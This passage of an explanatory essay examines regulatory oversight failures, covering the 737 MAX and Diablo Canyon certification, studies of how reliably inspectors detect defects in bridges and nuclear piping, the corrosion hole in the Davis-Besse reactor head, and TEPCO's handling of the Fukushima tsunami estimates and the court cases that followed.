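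Boeing acknowledged mistakes and said it had learned hard lessons from the accidents, but both it and the FAA maintained that the original aircraft complied with the regulations. The FAA told *The New York Times* in 2019 that the stronger version of MCAS had not required a new safety assessment because the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which it took to be high-speed cruise. That reasoning was based on how much a given tilt of the tail matters at each speed, and it gave too little weight to MCAS's ability to tilt the tail repeatedly while the pilots tried to work out what was wrong. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once each time the angle became too steep.

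### What led the reviewers past the faults

Both regulators relied on the company for the facts they reviewed. The NRC trusted that PG&E had analysed the right building, and the FAA used a safety assessment that described an earlier version of MCAS. A regulator cannot check every fact, so it has to check the system that produces them. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984), a study of nuclear plants for Congress, concluded that the NRC had done this badly across the industry. It had concentrated on "form and paper" and paid too little attention to how companies carried out their programmes and to the quality of the finished work. This fits Diablo Canyon, since visits to two offices in the autumn of 1981 revealed problems that had not come to light when the written programme was approved.

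In both cases, knowledge was clearly split between teams, though in different places. PG&E and Blume each handled part of the seismic analysis, and no one compared the drawing with the building it was supposed to represent. With MCAS, knowledge was also split within the regulator, as the FAA's test pilots knew something that its engineers needed.

The dispute over the earthquake fault at Diablo Canyon may also have drawn attention away from other problems. Years of argument about the fault did not reveal that engineers had used the wrong drawing. But the licensing board had also considered quality assurance and approved it, so the dispute cannot be the whole explanation. The FAA faced no comparable public dispute, but the inspector general reported that staff had concentrated early on features they considered riskier, such as the engines and new spoilers.

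Late design changes explain much more about the MAX than about PG&E's plant. Boeing's first assessment may have been reasonable for the original version of MCAS, and the trouble began when Boeing changed the design without updating the assessment. PG&E's second seismic design also created many chances for error, but the company completed it before the NRC issued the licence, so the NRC could have reviewed the final version.

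Evidence of schedule pressure comes mainly from Boeing. The company was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. The survey had no questions specifically about MCAS, and similar pressure may be common on projects that turn out well.

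The documents contain no similar evidence about Diablo Canyon's original approval, but the later check did run into a deadline. Teledyne Engineering Services issued its final report in June 1983, on the date PG&E's project team had asked for, although work on both sides was behind schedule. Teledyne marked each unfinished section as awaiting a supplement, so the NRC could at least see where the gaps were.

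### The certification law of 2020

Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to it. The FAA may not delegate approval of certain critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with that work.

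These rules address the late change, the untested assumption and the pressure on Boeing's staff quite directly. They do less about divided knowledge, because a company can only disclose what the people writing the disclosure know. The FAA still delegates some of the work because it does not have the staff to do it all. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff and reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere with them. But it also found that managers could still retaliate against those employees through decisions about pay and furloughs.

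## How often does an inspector find a defect that is there?

The reviewers of Diablo Canyon and the 737 MAX worked mostly from documents that the companies had supplied. Inspectors at a finished structure can look at the steel itself, but they still miss many defects. Researchers have measured how many by sending inspectors to search for defects that the researchers had already located. In the most favourable of the bridge trials, trained inspectors found about two-thirds of the cracks, and in other trials they found far fewer.

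### Forty-nine inspectors on seven bridges

American states have inspected their highway bridges to a national standard since 1971, but the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first thorough study of how accurate those inspections were. Researchers working for the agency gave 49 inspectors from 25 states the same tools and instructions, and watched them carry out ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania.

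Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which an inspector grades the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports below on a scale from 0 to 9. The federal government uses these grades to help decide which bridges qualify for repair money. Between them, the inspectors gave each part of a bridge an average of four or five different grades. The researchers predicted from this spread that 68% of grades would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If a deck's average grade is 5, one inspector could give it a 3 and another a 7 without either grade being unusual.

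Teams did little better when they measured damage instead of grading it. In another task, 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated, meaning a layer had come loose from the concrete beneath. According to the Federal Highway Administration, only six came within 5 percentage points of the researchers' figure.

The most discouraging result came from a close search of part of the Route 1 Bridge in Virginia. Forty-four inspectors had a lift to reach the steelwork and two hours to finish. The section had 174 places where a weld might crack. At seven of them, the researchers had found a crack indication, a visible line 5 to 30 mm long that might be a crack. The inspectors had 304 chances to report one of these lines and did so 12 times, or 3.9%. They also reported 43 suspected cracks at welds where the researchers had found nothing.

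This figure is a poor guide to how often inspectors miss real cracks. After the trial, the researchers tested the seven lines with dye and magnetic particles, which reveal cracks that are hard to see, and got no response from any. They concluded that the lines were probably not cracks. An inspector who noticed one and correctly judged it harmless would therefore have counted as missing it. The same section also had three loose bolted connections, whose nuts stood at least 4 mm from the plate they should have pressed against. Inspectors reported these on 31 of 128 occasions (24%), a more reliable result because the defects were certainly real.

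Some inspectors missed defects because they never looked at the parts that had them. The observers recorded that 42% of inspectors examined none of the welds on the brackets that carry utility lines, and only 56% examined more than three-quarters of the plates that join the bracing to the girders. One inspector declined the lift and used binoculars, and the quickest inspector finished in six minutes.

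Inspectors thought they had worked 63 cm from the welds on average, but the observers put the average at 120 cm. A few inspectors who stayed very far away explain most of this difference, since the median was 61 cm by both accounts. The inspectors who reported a crack indication had worked much closer, at about 33 cm.

The researchers looked for other differences between successful and unsuccessful inspectors. Those who found more than one loose connection took 85 minutes on average, while those who reported no defects of any kind took 43. Of the inspectors who reported a crack indication, 86% had said beforehand that they expected fatigue cracks, compared with 57% of the whole group. Experience did not seem to help. Inspectors who reported no defects had over 14 years of experience on average, about four more than the whole group. The percentages imply that only seven inspectors reported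 a crack indication. The researchers compared about 20 factors across several overlapping groups, so chance alone would have produced some differences.

### How long must a crack be?

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with better-known defects. At Purdue University in Indiana, the researchers built a steel frame to imitate a bridge and hung short pieces of girder and plate from it, about 7.6 metres above the ground. They made some cracks by loading the steel repeatedly, much as traffic does, and cut others at the edges of rivet holes with an electrically charged wire.

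Thirty inspectors from public agencies and private firms examined 147 painted pieces from a lift, taking just over four hours on average. The pieces contained 70 cracks. The average inspector found 46 of them, or 65%, while the best found 60 and the worst 22. Inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks each that did not exist. One inspector made 14 of these false calls and another made 268, and inspectors who made more false calls did not find more of the real cracks.

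An average of 65% hides the effect of size, so engineers usually draw a probability-of-detection curve, which shows how the chance of finding a crack changes with its length. Each inspector either found or missed each crack, which gave Campbell and colleagues 2,100 results. They fitted a smooth curve to these results with a log-odds model. In general form it is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*

where *p* is the probability of detection and *x* is the crack's length or the logarithm of its length. The fitting procedure chooses the values of *a* and *b* that best match the hits and misses. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of detection, so a crack with a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a crack with a 90% chance has odds of 9.

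The chance of detection reached 50% at a crack length of 1 inch (2.5 cm) and 90% at 5.5 inches (14 cm). Engineers normally also want a length at which they can be 95% confident that the chance of detection is at least 90%. Campbell and colleagues could not give one because the inspectors differed too much from each other. Three inspectors were no more likely to find long cracks than short ones. Without those three, the 90% length falls to 4.5 inches (11 cm), but a bridge owner would have to identify such inspectors before excluding them.

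The curve is probably also too high for short cracks in welds. Of the 24 cracks shorter than 1.5 inches, 17 were at rivet holes, where inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find a crack than they were to find one of the same length at a weld edge or where the steel had bent out of its plane. Inspectors would therefore have less than an even chance of finding a one-inch crack in a weld.

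All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks. The longest was 3.25 inches (8 cm), and according to the curve, each inspector had a better than even chance of finding a crack that long. If their results had been independent, the chance of all 30 missing it would have been less than one in a billion. Yet 23 of them found a half-inch crack at a rivet hole. Something about the position or appearance of the three cracks must have hidden them from everyone.

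Researchers stopped two other tests after 11 inspectors because the results were so poor. In one, the inspectors looked up from the ground, as they might in a routine inspection, and found 4% of the cracks, although the girders hid some from view. In the other, they inspected weathering steel, which forms a layer of rust instead of needing paint. They found 11% of the cracks even from the lift, and six of the 11 inspectors found none. The 11% figure is probably too low for a bridge in use, because rust had grown over the cracks in the test pieces, whereas traffic keeps opening a real crack and exposing fresh metal.

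The 65% detection rate for painted steel is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for routine inspections. The inspectors knew they were in a trial and were looking for cracks, and the instructions warned that any piece might have several. Most of them had seen few real fatigue cracks. Inspectors find it hard to stay alert when cracks almost never appear, but the trial avoided this problem because it had one crack for every two pieces of steel.

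Bridge owners have no clear way to pick out the better inspectors in advance. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell reports that personal characteristics and working conditions explained only a small part of the variation. An extra hour of inspection raised the chance of finding a crack by about 4 percentage points, and more years of experience slightly lowered it. Results also varied widely in Campbell's trials of drone-assisted inspection. Campbell mainly recommends requiring inspectors to pass a practical test on known cracks, in addition to the courses they already take.

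### Looking for cracks with sound

Many of the important cracks in a nuclear plant are hidden inside pipe walls. Technicians look for them by pressing a probe against the outside of the pipe, sending pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal and checking for echoes. Researchers test this method with a round robin, in which several teams examine the same samples. *Piping inspection round robin* describes one held in 1981 at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Seven field teams searched for cracks in three kinds of steel, using procedures that met the industry's code.

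The teams did best on ordinary steel with a protective lining, less well on wrought stainless steel and worst on cast stainless steel. Their estimates of crack depth had little relation to the true depths, which is a serious weakness because engineers need the depth to judge how soon a crack might break through the pipe. Later trials on nuclear welds also found large differences between teams, even though the conditions were easier than inside a plant.

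The results on cast stainless steel are poor because the metal's large, uneven grains scatter the ultrasound. A more careful technician with the same probe may therefore not do much better. Training can help technicians spot recognisable cracks, but they need a different method to find cracks that return no clear echo.

### Estimating what NRC inspectors miss

Experimenters can measure how often inspectors find cracks by planting some in test pieces, but nobody plants safety violations in a working reactor to test NRC inspectors. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, instead tried to estimate the missed violations statistically from records of more than 1,000 NRC inspections.

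Feinstein started from a Poisson model, which describes how many events to expect in a period when they occur at random at some average rate. If a plant commits an average of λ violations between inspections and an inspector detects each with probability *p*, the average number of reported violations is λ*p*, so the count alone is not enough to determine either λ or *p*.

To separate λ from *p*, a researcher needs a factor that affects one and not the other. The plant's design and owner may affect how many violations occur, while the choice of inspector mainly affects how many are found. If two inspectors visit similar plants, and one reports six violations per visit while the other reports three, the second probably detects about half as large a share as the first and so misses at least half of the violations. The comparison does not show how many the first inspector misses, and any estimate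 of that depends much more on the model's assumptions.

Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. Suppose that six new violations arise between visits and that the inspector finds half of those present. The missed ones build up until there are 12 at each visit, and the inspector finds six. If a new inspector then takes over who finds three-quarters, the first visit yields nine, and later counts fall back towards six as the backlog shrinks. In the long run both inspectors report six violations per visit, but the first leaves six undetected each time and the second only two. A rise in findings after a change of inspector may therefore reflect violations missed earlier more than any change in the plant.

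Feinstein used the model to rank plants by their tendency to commit violations and to study how detection rates varied among inspectors. He also examined how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences, events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. This comparison helps check the model's estimates, since nobody can observe undetected violations directly. If the estimates are reasonably accurate and the violations affect safety, plants with more undetected violations should have more abnormal occurrences later. Such a link would not prove that the violations caused the occurrences, because a badly managed plant may break more rules and also have more abnormal occurrences for other reasons.

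### Differences between NRC regions

More recent figures also suggest that the number of findings depends on who is inspecting. GAO compared the NRC's four regional offices from 2000 to 2012. In this table, "low-level" means green findings and the least serious class of violation, and "serious" means everything above that.

| Region | Low-level findings per reactor | Inspection hours per reactor | Low-level findings per 1,000 hours | Serious findings per reactor |
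|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 96.8 | 21,600 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 16,100 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 21,100 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 153.6 | 18,900 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Inspectors in the West recorded 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. They spent somewhat more hours on each reactor, but they also recorded 2.3 times as many findings per hour. (GAO gives a larger gap, of more than 3.5 times, because it divides the findings per hour by the number of reactors as well. That seems to be a mistake, since a region with more reactors already has more hours.)

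NRC officials suggested that older reactors produce more findings, but the West's reactors were the youngest, at 28 years on average compared with 33 in the Southeast. They also pointed out that a company with several plants can fix a problem at all of them after an inspector finds it at one. This may explain part of the gap between the West and the Southeast, because 94% of the Southeast's reactors belonged to such fleets, compared with 24% of the West's. It does not fit the other two regions, because the Midwest had both a larger share of its reactors in fleets and more findings than the Northeast.

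The serious findings are the best evidence that inspectors' habits affect the number of findings. If western plants had been in much worse condition than southeastern ones, they would probably have had many more serious findings too, but the two regions had almost the same number per reactor. NRC headquarters helps to assess serious findings, whereas regional staff have more freedom with minor ones. Some officials told GAO that the western office pursued small problems more aggressively, and that regional managers disagreed about which problems were too minor to record. A region can also combine several problems into one finding or report them separately. Southeastern inspectors may have seen some of the additional problems and decided not to write them up, so the gap does not show that they missed them all. The NRC had not fully analysed the causes when GAO reported.

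### What repeated visits add

Repeated inspections can find most of the defects in a facility if each visit gives inspectors an independent chance of detecting every remaining defect. If that chance is *p* on each visit, the share found after *n* visits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 50%, inspectors find 97% of the defects in five visits.

The result is much worse if the method cannot detect some defects, such as a crack behind a plate that nobody removes. Suppose that 30% of defects are undetectable and each visit finds half of the detectable ones that remain. Five visits then find 97% of the detectable 70%, or 68% of all defects, and further visits cannot raise the total above 70%. The table shows how many new defects each visit would find, on average, if there were 100 at the start and the owner repaired each one after it was found.

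| Visit | New defects found if all are within reach | New defects found if 30 are beyond reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Total | 96.9 | 67.8 |

An owner who sees only the inspection reports cannot tell these two situations apart. In both, each visit finds half as many defects as the one before, and the fifth finds only a few, but about three defects remain in one case and about 32 in the other. A long series of clean inspections is therefore weak evidence of safety if every visit used the same method.

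Real inspections probably lie between these two cases. The Federal Highway Administration found that some inspectors tended to notice small, detailed defects from one bridge to the next, while others tended to notice large distortions. A second inspection by the same person will therefore usually find fewer new defects than one by someone with different habits, and using a different method may find even more.

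### What a second team can reveal

The findings of two independent teams can also be used to estimate how many defects both missed. Caseley and colleagues applied this method to two companies' lists of hazards. Suppose the first team finds 20 defects and the second finds 15, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different defects, so an estimated 21 remain undiscovered.

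The estimate is too low if there are defects that neither team could have found. Suppose the 50 are only the defects these teams could have found, and another 20 are inside a sealed section that neither opened. The two lists would be the same and the calculation would still give 50, but the true total would be 70, and the teams would have missed 41.

The bias occurs even when every defect can be found. If a facility has 40 easy defects and 60 difficult ones, and each team finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the difficult ones, each team will find about 26 defects. About 11 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate will then be about 64 defects, although there are 100.

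Other errors can make the estimate too high. If one team looks mainly for small cracks and the other for bent girders, their lists will overlap little even if the teams together have missed few defects. False calls also raise the estimate, because a defect that one team imagined will seldom appear on the other team's list. At Purdue the average inspector reported almost twice as many false cracks as real ones, so somebody would have to check every report before using the method. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. If the two teams in the first example had found 4 defects in common instead of 6, the estimate would have been 75.

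Adding more teams reduces the effect of luck but does not help with defects that all of them tend to miss. Together, the 30 inspectors at Purdue found 67 of the 70 cracks, and most inspectors found well over half on their own. An estimate of the total based on their lists would probably have been about 67, with no sign of the other three cracks, one of which was 8 cm long.

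## Why do regulators let a plant run after warning signs appear?

Some hazards go unaddressed even after warning signs appear. For more than three years, NRC inspectors knew of an unexplained leak, clogged filters and rust at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. In late 2001 the agency drafted an order to shut the plant, then let it run for seven more weeks. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, engineers working for the owner calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood the site. The owner had not built defences against such a wave when one arrived in 2011.

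### How acid ate through the reactor's lid

The reactor at Davis-Besse sat in a steel vessel whose lid, called the vessel head, was about 17 cm thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the head and held the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water inside was under high pressure and contained boric acid, which also helps to control the reaction.

When water containing boric acid escapes through a crack, it usually turns to steam and leaves dry acid crystals that do little harm. But some of the water may stay liquid, and the acid in it becomes more concentrated as it evaporates. In tests, boric acid solutions had corroded steel at about 10 cm a year. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, some of the agency's staff knew of these results, but most did not.

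At Davis-Besse, a long crack opened in one nozzle. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, about a tenth of a litre, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). NRC rules allowed 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources. Acid in the leaking water ate a pineapple-sized hole through the full thickness of the reactor head, down to a stainless-steel lining about 5 mm thick. The lining held back the reactor's pressure, though it wasn't designed to, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and if the emergency systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

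Workers found the hole in March 2002, when a nozzle they were repairing tipped to one side. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. In 2004 the agency made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

### What the inspectors saw

Until mid-1998, FirstEnergy measured unexplained leakage of no more than about 0.06 gallons a minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8. The company traced most of this to a faulty valve and repaired it in 1999, but afterwards the leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times the old level. NRC inspectors did not pursue the increase because the leakage was well under the limit of one gallon a minute.

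Boric acid was also settling around the reactor building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust particles. NRC inspectors described this in 1999 as a "distraction to plant personnel".

A FirstEnergy official said that during refuelling in 2000 he showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but said he would not have thought them important at the time. The plant's other resident inspector said he might have read the report and assumed that workers would clean the head before restarting the reactor. The workers did not finish cleaning it, although the company recorded the job as complete.

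Unlike the bridge inspectors in Virginia and Indiana, who often missed defects, the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the signs of one but did not know what they meant, and did not report enough for a specialist to work it out. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling did not know about the NRC's warnings about boric acid, and the supervisor responsible for that work did not know about the deposits. In April 2000 the NRC began to exclude minor problems from its inspection reports, so the leakage no longer appeared in them. In the same year it dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes, which inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority.

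Better communication might not have been enough. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only if someone had judged the signs a significant safety concern.

The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a "good performer" and gave less attention to plants it rated well. Its regional office was concentrating on plants with known problems, and it left the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse empty for a total of about a year and a half between 1997 and 2000. The good rating was partly self-confirming, because with fewer inspections the NRC had fewer chances to learn that it was wrong. From April 2000 until the hole was found, every rating the plant received was green.

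After the discovery, the NRC found that FirstEnergy had for more than a decade put off a change that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. Workers had to look at it through openings of 13 by 18 cm.

The NRC task force found that in 1993 the agency and the industry had already considered whether a leaking nozzle could badly corrode a vessel head. They judged this unlikely because workers would notice the leak first. This reasoning depended on someone recognising the deposits as a sign of a leaking nozzle, which nobody did at Davis-Besse.

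### The shutdown order

In the spring of 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, whereas earlier cracks had mostly run lengthwise. A crack around a nozzle is more dangerous because the pressure inside the vessel may break the nozzle off and eject it. In August the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to delay it until April 2002, when its reactor would already be shut down for refueling.

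There was strong evidence that Davis-Besse had cracked and leaking nozzles. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them. GAO counts three of those reactors with cracks running around a nozzle, while the NRC task force counts five. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely at Davis-Besse.

NRC rules required the plant to shut down within 36 hours if anyone found a leak through the vessel or its nozzles. But the NRC decided it could not order a shutdown on this ground without direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get while the reactor was running. GAO called this a Catch-22. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that if the NRC always needed irrefutable proof, it would probably never order a shutdown.

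NRC staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such an order, so they used the guidance for licence changes. Its five safety principles required Davis-Besse to meet the inspection requirements, keep several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the head and nozzles. In September the staff judged that the plant met only the inspection requirements, and they later concluded that it probably did not meet those either. The guidance did not specify what to do when a plant failed to meet the principles.

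At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor about 4°C cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. NRC managers asked their staff whether they were concerned about letting the reactor run until February. Some were, but none told the managers that the cracks were probably bad enough to eject a nozzle. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

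One NRC official dismissed the company's measures as "window dressing". NRC staff had given significant weight to the operator who would start the cooling, but the agency later learned that the operator would have had other duties.

The NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it did not explain its reasons to FirstEnergy until December 2002. That month the NRC's inspector general reported that the agency had made the decision in large part to save the company money. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the files that settled the dispute.

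### The risk estimate

The NRC calculated the risk in two steps. It estimated that a nozzle would break off and leave a hole in the vessel about once in 50 years. It then took FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that such a hole would lead to core damage, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or about 1 in 18,500. This was an addition to the plant's ordinary risk of core damage, and it roughly doubled it. For the seven weeks of extra operation, the NRC put the added chance at about 5 in a million. (Simple proportion gives about 7 in a million. NRC officials later denied that they had used the figure of 5, but it appears in their own written assessment.)

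Three engineering professors who advised GAO found serious faults in this estimate. The NRC had considered only cracks that could break a nozzle off. It had left out corrosion of the head, although operators in France had encountered the problem in the previous decade, and ignored lengthwise cracks, which give acid more room to collect. It also had not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, which the professors thought would have been large enough to make the figure of questionable value.

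Even with these omissions, the estimate exceeded the NRC's guidelines. The agency generally refuses a licence change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of core damage, and the estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times that. When the NRC relaxes a plant's operating rules, the suggested limit is 5 in 10 million, and the estimate for the seven weeks was ten times that. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. They had not recorded this reasoning when they made the decision.

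It is unclear how much the number mattered. One official relied on it to support the February date, a second ignored it but supported the same date, and a third thought the data were too poor for any such calculation and wanted the plant shut in December.

When FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles, the number and size of the cracks matched what NRC staff had predicted. The danger came from acid eating the steel, which the staff's calculation had left out. This had been going on for years, and the seven-week delay was a small part of that time, so the NRC's failure to follow up the rust and the leak in 1999 and 2000 mattered more than its agreement to the delay.

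GAO criticised how the NRC had decided on the delay, but did not call the delay itself wrong, given what the agency knew at the time. The NRC disagreed with two of GAO's five recommendations. One of the two was that it write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including the standard of evidence. The NRC replied that it already had enough guidance.

GAO also recommended that the NRC assess each operator's safety culture, meaning whether its managers and staff put safety first, as an early warning of trouble. The NRC objected that this would draw it into managing the plants. GAO replied that the agency would only be analysing information. The NRC had just done something similar at Davis-Besse, where it made the company's safety culture a condition of restarting the reactor.

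### A wave higher than the site

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a Chilean earthquake had reached on that coast in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the height with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and voluntarily adopted 5.7 metres. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) reports that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, did not review this calculation or update the plant's licensing documents.

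TEPCO's calculation assumed that no great tsunami would originate off Fukushima. In July 2002, a government research body forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause one anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the part off Fukushima. In September 2006, the government issued new seismic guidelines, and NISA asked every operator to check its existing plants against them. The guidelines mentioned tsunamis for the first time, but only in general terms. Operators had to consider any tsunami they could reasonably expect during a plant's life, even if the chance was very low.

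According to court records cited in Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, TEPCO's civil engineers then decided to use the government's forecast in the re-check. In spring 2008 a subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, and the engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall.

| Height above sea level | |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | Tsunami in the original licence |
| 4 m | Buildings where the plant drew in seawater for cooling |
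| 5.7 m | TEPCO's revised tsunami, 2002 |
| 10 m | Ground under the main buildings |
| 14–15 m | Flood level in many areas of the site, March 2011 |
| 15.7 m | Highest level in the 2008 calculation |

On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast. TEPCO would keep its existing design height until the results were available. The manager who had prepared the proposal testified that he "lost heart". A colleague expected the study to confirm that defences were necessary, because he knew of no technical reason to reject the forecast. Their group manager saw the decision as buying time.

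The engineers' managers were less convinced. One told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to build defences against a 15.7-metre tsunami, but admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, told the government's inquiry that academics could call such an event possible, but that this was not a sufficient basis for designing a plant. He also described himself as almost an amateur in the subject.

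In 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan defences. The head of another group asked how manufacturers could work on the problem when nobody had settled the height of the wave. The civil engineers could not settle it until the study was finished, so the proposal failed.

A senior official at NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, confirmed to the Carnegie Endowment that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed calculations of how far a tsunami would run up the Fukushima Daiichi site. In February 2011, NISA allowed the plant's oldest reactor to run for another ten years after a review that dealt mainly with ageing equipment and did not reconsider tsunamis.

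That month a NISA examiner told TEPCO that the agency might issue instructions, depending on what the government's earthquake researchers said in their next forecast. On 3 March TEPCO asked the ministry responsible to reword a draft that could be read as saying huge tsunamis had struck the area repeatedly. By 8 March officials had added a sentence saying there was not enough data to be sure. TEPCO gave NISA its 2008 results on 7 March. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, the plant lost almost all its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

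A year after the accident, the Carnegie Endowment linked the 2008 calculations to a repeat of an earthquake in the year 869. But the court records link the 15.7-metre figure to the government's 2002 forecast. The court records are the better source on this point because they include documents and testimony that did not start to become public until 2017.

The official inquiries of 2012 also lacked some of this evidence. The parliamentary commission accused TEPCO of using its close ties with regulators to influence them and then leaving them to take responsibility. The government's inquiry said employees worked in separate compartments without an overall view. Both criticisms fit the later evidence, but according to Okuyama, neither inquiry described how managers had rejected the engineers' proposals.

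Without closing the plant, TEPCO could have waterproofed the rooms that held the emergency generators or put spare generators on higher ground. Another company had begun similar work at Tokai-2, a plant further down the coast, and had finished sealing one of its two seawater pump pits when the tsunami came. That pit stayed dry, and its pumps kept two of the plant's three emergency generators running. Water entered the unfinished pit, and the plant lost its third generator.

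### What the Japanese courts decided

The only criminal trial over the accident concerned three TEPCO executives, including Muto. Prosecutors held them responsible for the deaths of 44 people, mostly sick or elderly, who had to leave their homes or hospitals. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three, ruling that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023 (Reuters, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex-Tepco execs over Fukushima disaster*, 2023).

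Arab News reported in March 2025 that the Supreme Court had finalized the acquittals of Muto and one colleague. The third defendant had died. The court also called a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, according to Newsday. On this view, the government's forecast was not reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant.

In a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court took the opposite view in 2022. It found that the forecast had "a considerable scientific reliability" and that nuclear operators must guard against even remote dangers (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). It ordered four former executives to pay 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025, again finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami (*The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*).

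People who fled the area have also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, and other courts have followed that ruling. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* describes one later case, in which the Tokyo High Court reasoned that a seawall based on the estimates of the time would not have kept the water out.

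The Osaka District Court ruled the same way on 2 September 2026, ordering TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total, according to Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). The plaintiffs said they would appeal. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that TEPCO must again pay compensation after a ruling by the Sendai High Court on 16 October.

The courts had some reason to be cautious. The forecast was for an earthquake of about magnitude 8. The real one released roughly 30 times as much energy, and its size surprised seismologists generally. The 2008 calculation came close to the actual flood level but assumed a much smaller earthquake.

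The seawall argument is weaker as a defence of the regulator, because it doesn't account for the waterproofing that worked at Tokai-2. The criminal courts also had to decide whether particular people were guilty, and a regulator can reasonably demand precautions on much less evidence than a conviction requires.

### Who had to prove what

At both FirstEnergy and TEPCO, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to act, and the reactors kept running while everyone waited for better evidence. In August 2001 the NRC asked FirstEnergy to show that its reactor was safe to run, but by the end of November NRC managers were asking their own staff whether it was dangerous. The plant kept running because nobody could say that a nozzle was likely to break off. At TEPCO, the civil engineers had to show that the higher tsunami estimate was a sound basis for design, while their managers could keep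 the old figure without defending it.

National habits do not explain this very well. The American regulator was less cautious about nozzles than Japan, which had replaced the vessel heads it considered most likely to crack even though inspectors had not yet found cracks in them, or France, which had required thorough inspections at every refuelling. But the Japanese regulator was careless about tsunamis.

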